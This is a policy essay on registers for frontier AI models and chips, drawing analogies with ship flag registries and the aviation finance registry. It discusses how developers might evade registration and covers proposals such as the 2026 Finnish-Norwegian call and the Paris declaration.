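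### Who wants the register to be complete

A lender that leaves its claim out of the International Registry may lose millions of dollars to another lender. Lenders also want others to file, because they rely on searches of the registry before lending, so the registry needs no inspectors to find missing claims. Shipowners don't depend on each other's honesty in this way, and an owner that evades sanctions will pay more for a flag whose officials ask no questions.

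Frontier developers are closer to shipowners. No developer loses its model to a rival because the rival registered first, and a developer learns nothing from a confidential register. The strictness of an AI register would therefore depend on outsiders who could refuse to deal with an unregistered model, as port inspectors and lenders do with ships. Hadfield's proposal to make business customers check the register is an attempt to give them this role.

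Fees also matter because a registry that depends on them has a reason to keep its customers happy, especially if they can leave. New York's office depends on fees too, but the developers it registers can't switch to another office without giving up business in New York. Its funding is therefore safer than that of a small open ship register.

### Could a developer choose a lenient country?

Current AI registers cover what a company does or sells in a territory, wherever it has its headquarters, so they do not work like a ship's flag. A company that moved to an island with no AI law would still have the same registration duties as long as it kept its customers.

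If governments agreed to recognize one another's registrations, as McKernon and colleagues suggest they might, they could accidentally create flags of convenience. A developer would file wherever the questions were easiest and present that entry everywhere else. Governments should therefore agree on a standard set of facts, but each should keep the power to question the developer and test its model. Port inspectors already do this with ships. They accept a foreign certificate as a starting point but hold the ship if they find a crack in its hull.

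The best rule depends on what the registry is trying to find.

| What ties a model to a country | What the rule would cover | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's legal home | All its models, including internal ones | Move the company or set up a foreign subsidiary |
| The place of sale | Any model with customers in the country | Stay out of that market, or keep the model internal |
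| The data center that trains it | Training in the country, whether or not the model goes on sale | Train abroad or divide the work |
| The chips | Large clusters, if all the main suppliers report sales | Smuggle chips, or rent them through other companies |

A rule based on sale has more force in a large market than in a small one. A developer won't leave the European market to avoid filing a form, but it might skip a country with few customers. Small countries could solve this by acting together, as the European port authorities do.

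A rule based on data centers would also cover internal models while they are in training. Data centers are hard to move, and they use so much electricity that officials can usually find them. A finished model is much easier to move than a ship. A ten-gigabit-per-second connection could send a two-terabyte file of weights to another country in less than half an hour. The rule would therefore have to apply before or during training, because afterwards the weights might already have left the country.

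Developers could also avoid registration by splitting a training run across countries. Suppose a company divides a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations evenly among three countries, each of which requires registration when local data centers perform more than 10^26. Each country's data centers perform only 4 × 10^25, so nobody has to file. To prevent this, the law would have to apply the threshold to the whole run and make each data center report which customer ran it.

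Countries might still compete for data centers by promising not to ask such questions. They could gain much more than Liberia's $30 million a year, because a single large site can bring in billions of dollars of investment. But they would also need imported chips, nearly all of which come from a few suppliers. If the governments that control those supplies required a register as a condition of export, host countries would have much less freedom to be lenient than flag states have.

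### Registers of chips, and ratings for countries

In 2024, Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed an international register of advanced AI chips, to which makers and resellers would report every transfer. Officials could then see where enough chips had accumulated to train a frontier model. Yonadav Shavit had proposed in 2023 that the chips occasionally save a record of a model's weights during training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's account. A chip register is the more practical starting point because it needs no new hardware, but it would show only who had the chips, not what they were computing.

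Like aircraft, AI chips are expensive and have serial numbers, and lenders already accept them as security. The American cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips in 2023. The Cape Town Convention allows later protocols for other valuable mobile equipment if each item is uniquely identifiable, so governments could in principle add AI chips. Lenders would file to protect their loans, which would give officials a partial record of the world's computing power without having to compel anyone to register.

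The map would have large gaps, because the richest technology companies can buy chips without pledging them to a lender, and a filing lists only the borrower, who may rent the chips to somebody else. Lenders also have less need for an international register when equipment stays in one building for years, since national registers already protect their claims. A chip protocol might be worth having for finance, but governments would still need compulsory reports for safety.

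In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that an international body certify countries instead of companies, by checking whether each country's AI rules and enforcement met a common standard. Member countries would refuse imports that depended on AI from uncertified countries and would restrict chip exports to those countries. The scheme resembles port inspectors' ranking of flags, but its penalty is much harsher, and it would directly discourage lenient registers. Its weakness is that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, and a small country could hardly afford to cut off trade with either.

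### The call from Finland and Norway

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories ask companies to accept compulsory testing before release and independent evaluation. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

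The text does not propose a register of models, training runs, chips or developers, but an institution with these tasks would probably need one. It would have to know that a dangerous new model existed before it could call a meeting about it. It might rely on national registers, but many of the signatories' countries have none. The signatories listed on the Finnish president's site include leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The United States and China are missing, so the institution might have no way to inspect most frontier developers in their home countries.

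Nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, went a little further in Paris on 9 November. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could hold testing methods and the results of stress tests.

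Such a repository would make it easier to compare the models in it. But it is a library of results and does not require a developer to list every frontier model, so a missing model would prove nothing. The signatories could easily fix this by having each company also file a dated list of its model families, including those in internal use, even where the test results must stay secret. Developers that didn't sign would still be absent, and governments would need control over sales or chips to bring them in.
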